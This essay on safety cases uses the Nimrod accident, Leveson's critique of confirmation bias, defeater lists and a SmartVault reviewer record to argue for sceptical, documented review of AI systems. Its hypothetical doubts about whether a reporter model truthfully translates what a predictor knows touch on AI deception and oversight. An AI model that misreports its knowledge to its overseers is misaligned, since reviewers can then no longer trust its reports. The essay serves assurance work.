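In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated the accident for the British government, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers.

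According to Haddon-Cave's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The fire hazard was among these, and nobody resolved it before treating the work as finished. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the task was to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, when the writers should have been looking for gaps.

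Confirmation bias is central to MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. In the *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson complains that Leveson gives much more attention to Nimrod than to people who have found safety cases useful. But he agrees that there is little rigorous evidence that safety cases work, because serious accidents are rare and it is hard to show what prevented one that never happened. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible danger, but they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers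 only write a safety case at the end of development.

That criticism may be fairer for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as a justification for a finished system, whereas established industries use it throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. By the end of development, a company has spent its money and announced a release date, which makes a fatal objection harder to act on. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before a training run continues would help if the company is willing to stop the run.

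Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", as he recalled in a 2017 speech, and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. He also thought the people who operate a system should help write its case, because the Nimrod's had lacked their input. Giving somebody else the job of attacking the case will probably change much more than a new name, which will make little difference if the same people write the document for the same reasons.

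*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence against confirmation bias. It also recommends recording the defeaters, so that a later reviewer can see which doubts people raised and why they dropped them.

An outside team can also help estimate how many defeaters are missing. Suppose the developer lists 20. The outside team makes its own list of 15 without seeing the developer's, and 10 appear on both. The developer found two thirds of the outside team's defeaters, so if it found two thirds of all defeaters, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different defeaters, which leaves about five that neither team has found. If the teams tend to miss the same defeaters, the true number is higher.

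Sceptical debate also needs people who feel free to disagree. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. According to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. But a company that relies on written dissents needs clear rules about what employees may share and with whom, or some objections may never reach the case.

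### What the reviewer should leave behind

A reviewer's decision may still apply after everyone who took part in it has left, so somebody who wants to use the system differently two years later needs to know what the reviewer decided and why. For the SmartVault, suppose the owner first tries the reporter with a replica diamond. A failure would do four times as much harm as a success would do good, so the owner can accept up to a 20% chance of failure. The case with 84% support passes because it leaves 16% doubt. The crane adds 0.1% to the doubts, and the owner accepts that addition.

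| Entry | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Accepted for six months, to guard a replica. Covers the present AI and plans of up to 50 actions. Not accepted for the real diamond. |
| Standard | At most a 20% chance that the top claim is false. The reviewer estimates 16.1% at worst. |
| Assumptions | The predictor keeps track of the diamond, the reporter is a direct translator on these plans, and the limits hold. These three claims are sufficient. |
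| Open objections | A 10% doubt that the reporter is a direct translator. A 0.1% doubt about the crane, which the owner has accepted in writing. |
| Dissent | One reviewer thinks the swap tests were too easy and would put the second claim at 80%. |
| What would reopen the decision | Retraining or replacing the AI, longer plans, an inspection that contradicts the reporter, or a published failure of a similar reporter. |

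The dissent matters because the trial should not go ahead if the second claim has only 80% support. The minimum for the whole case would then be 74%, before counting the crane. The reviewer should therefore explain why the majority kept the figure at 90%, and the developer should run harder swap tests as early in the trial as possible.

The reviewer should write the last entry before the trial begins, because once an inspection has contradicted the reporter, the developer will have reasons to call the contradiction an exception, and the owner may have grown used to relying on the reporter's answers. METR (2026) set a condition of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report before the company had published the revised version. It said it would publish another review if changes in the published text materially affected its opinions.
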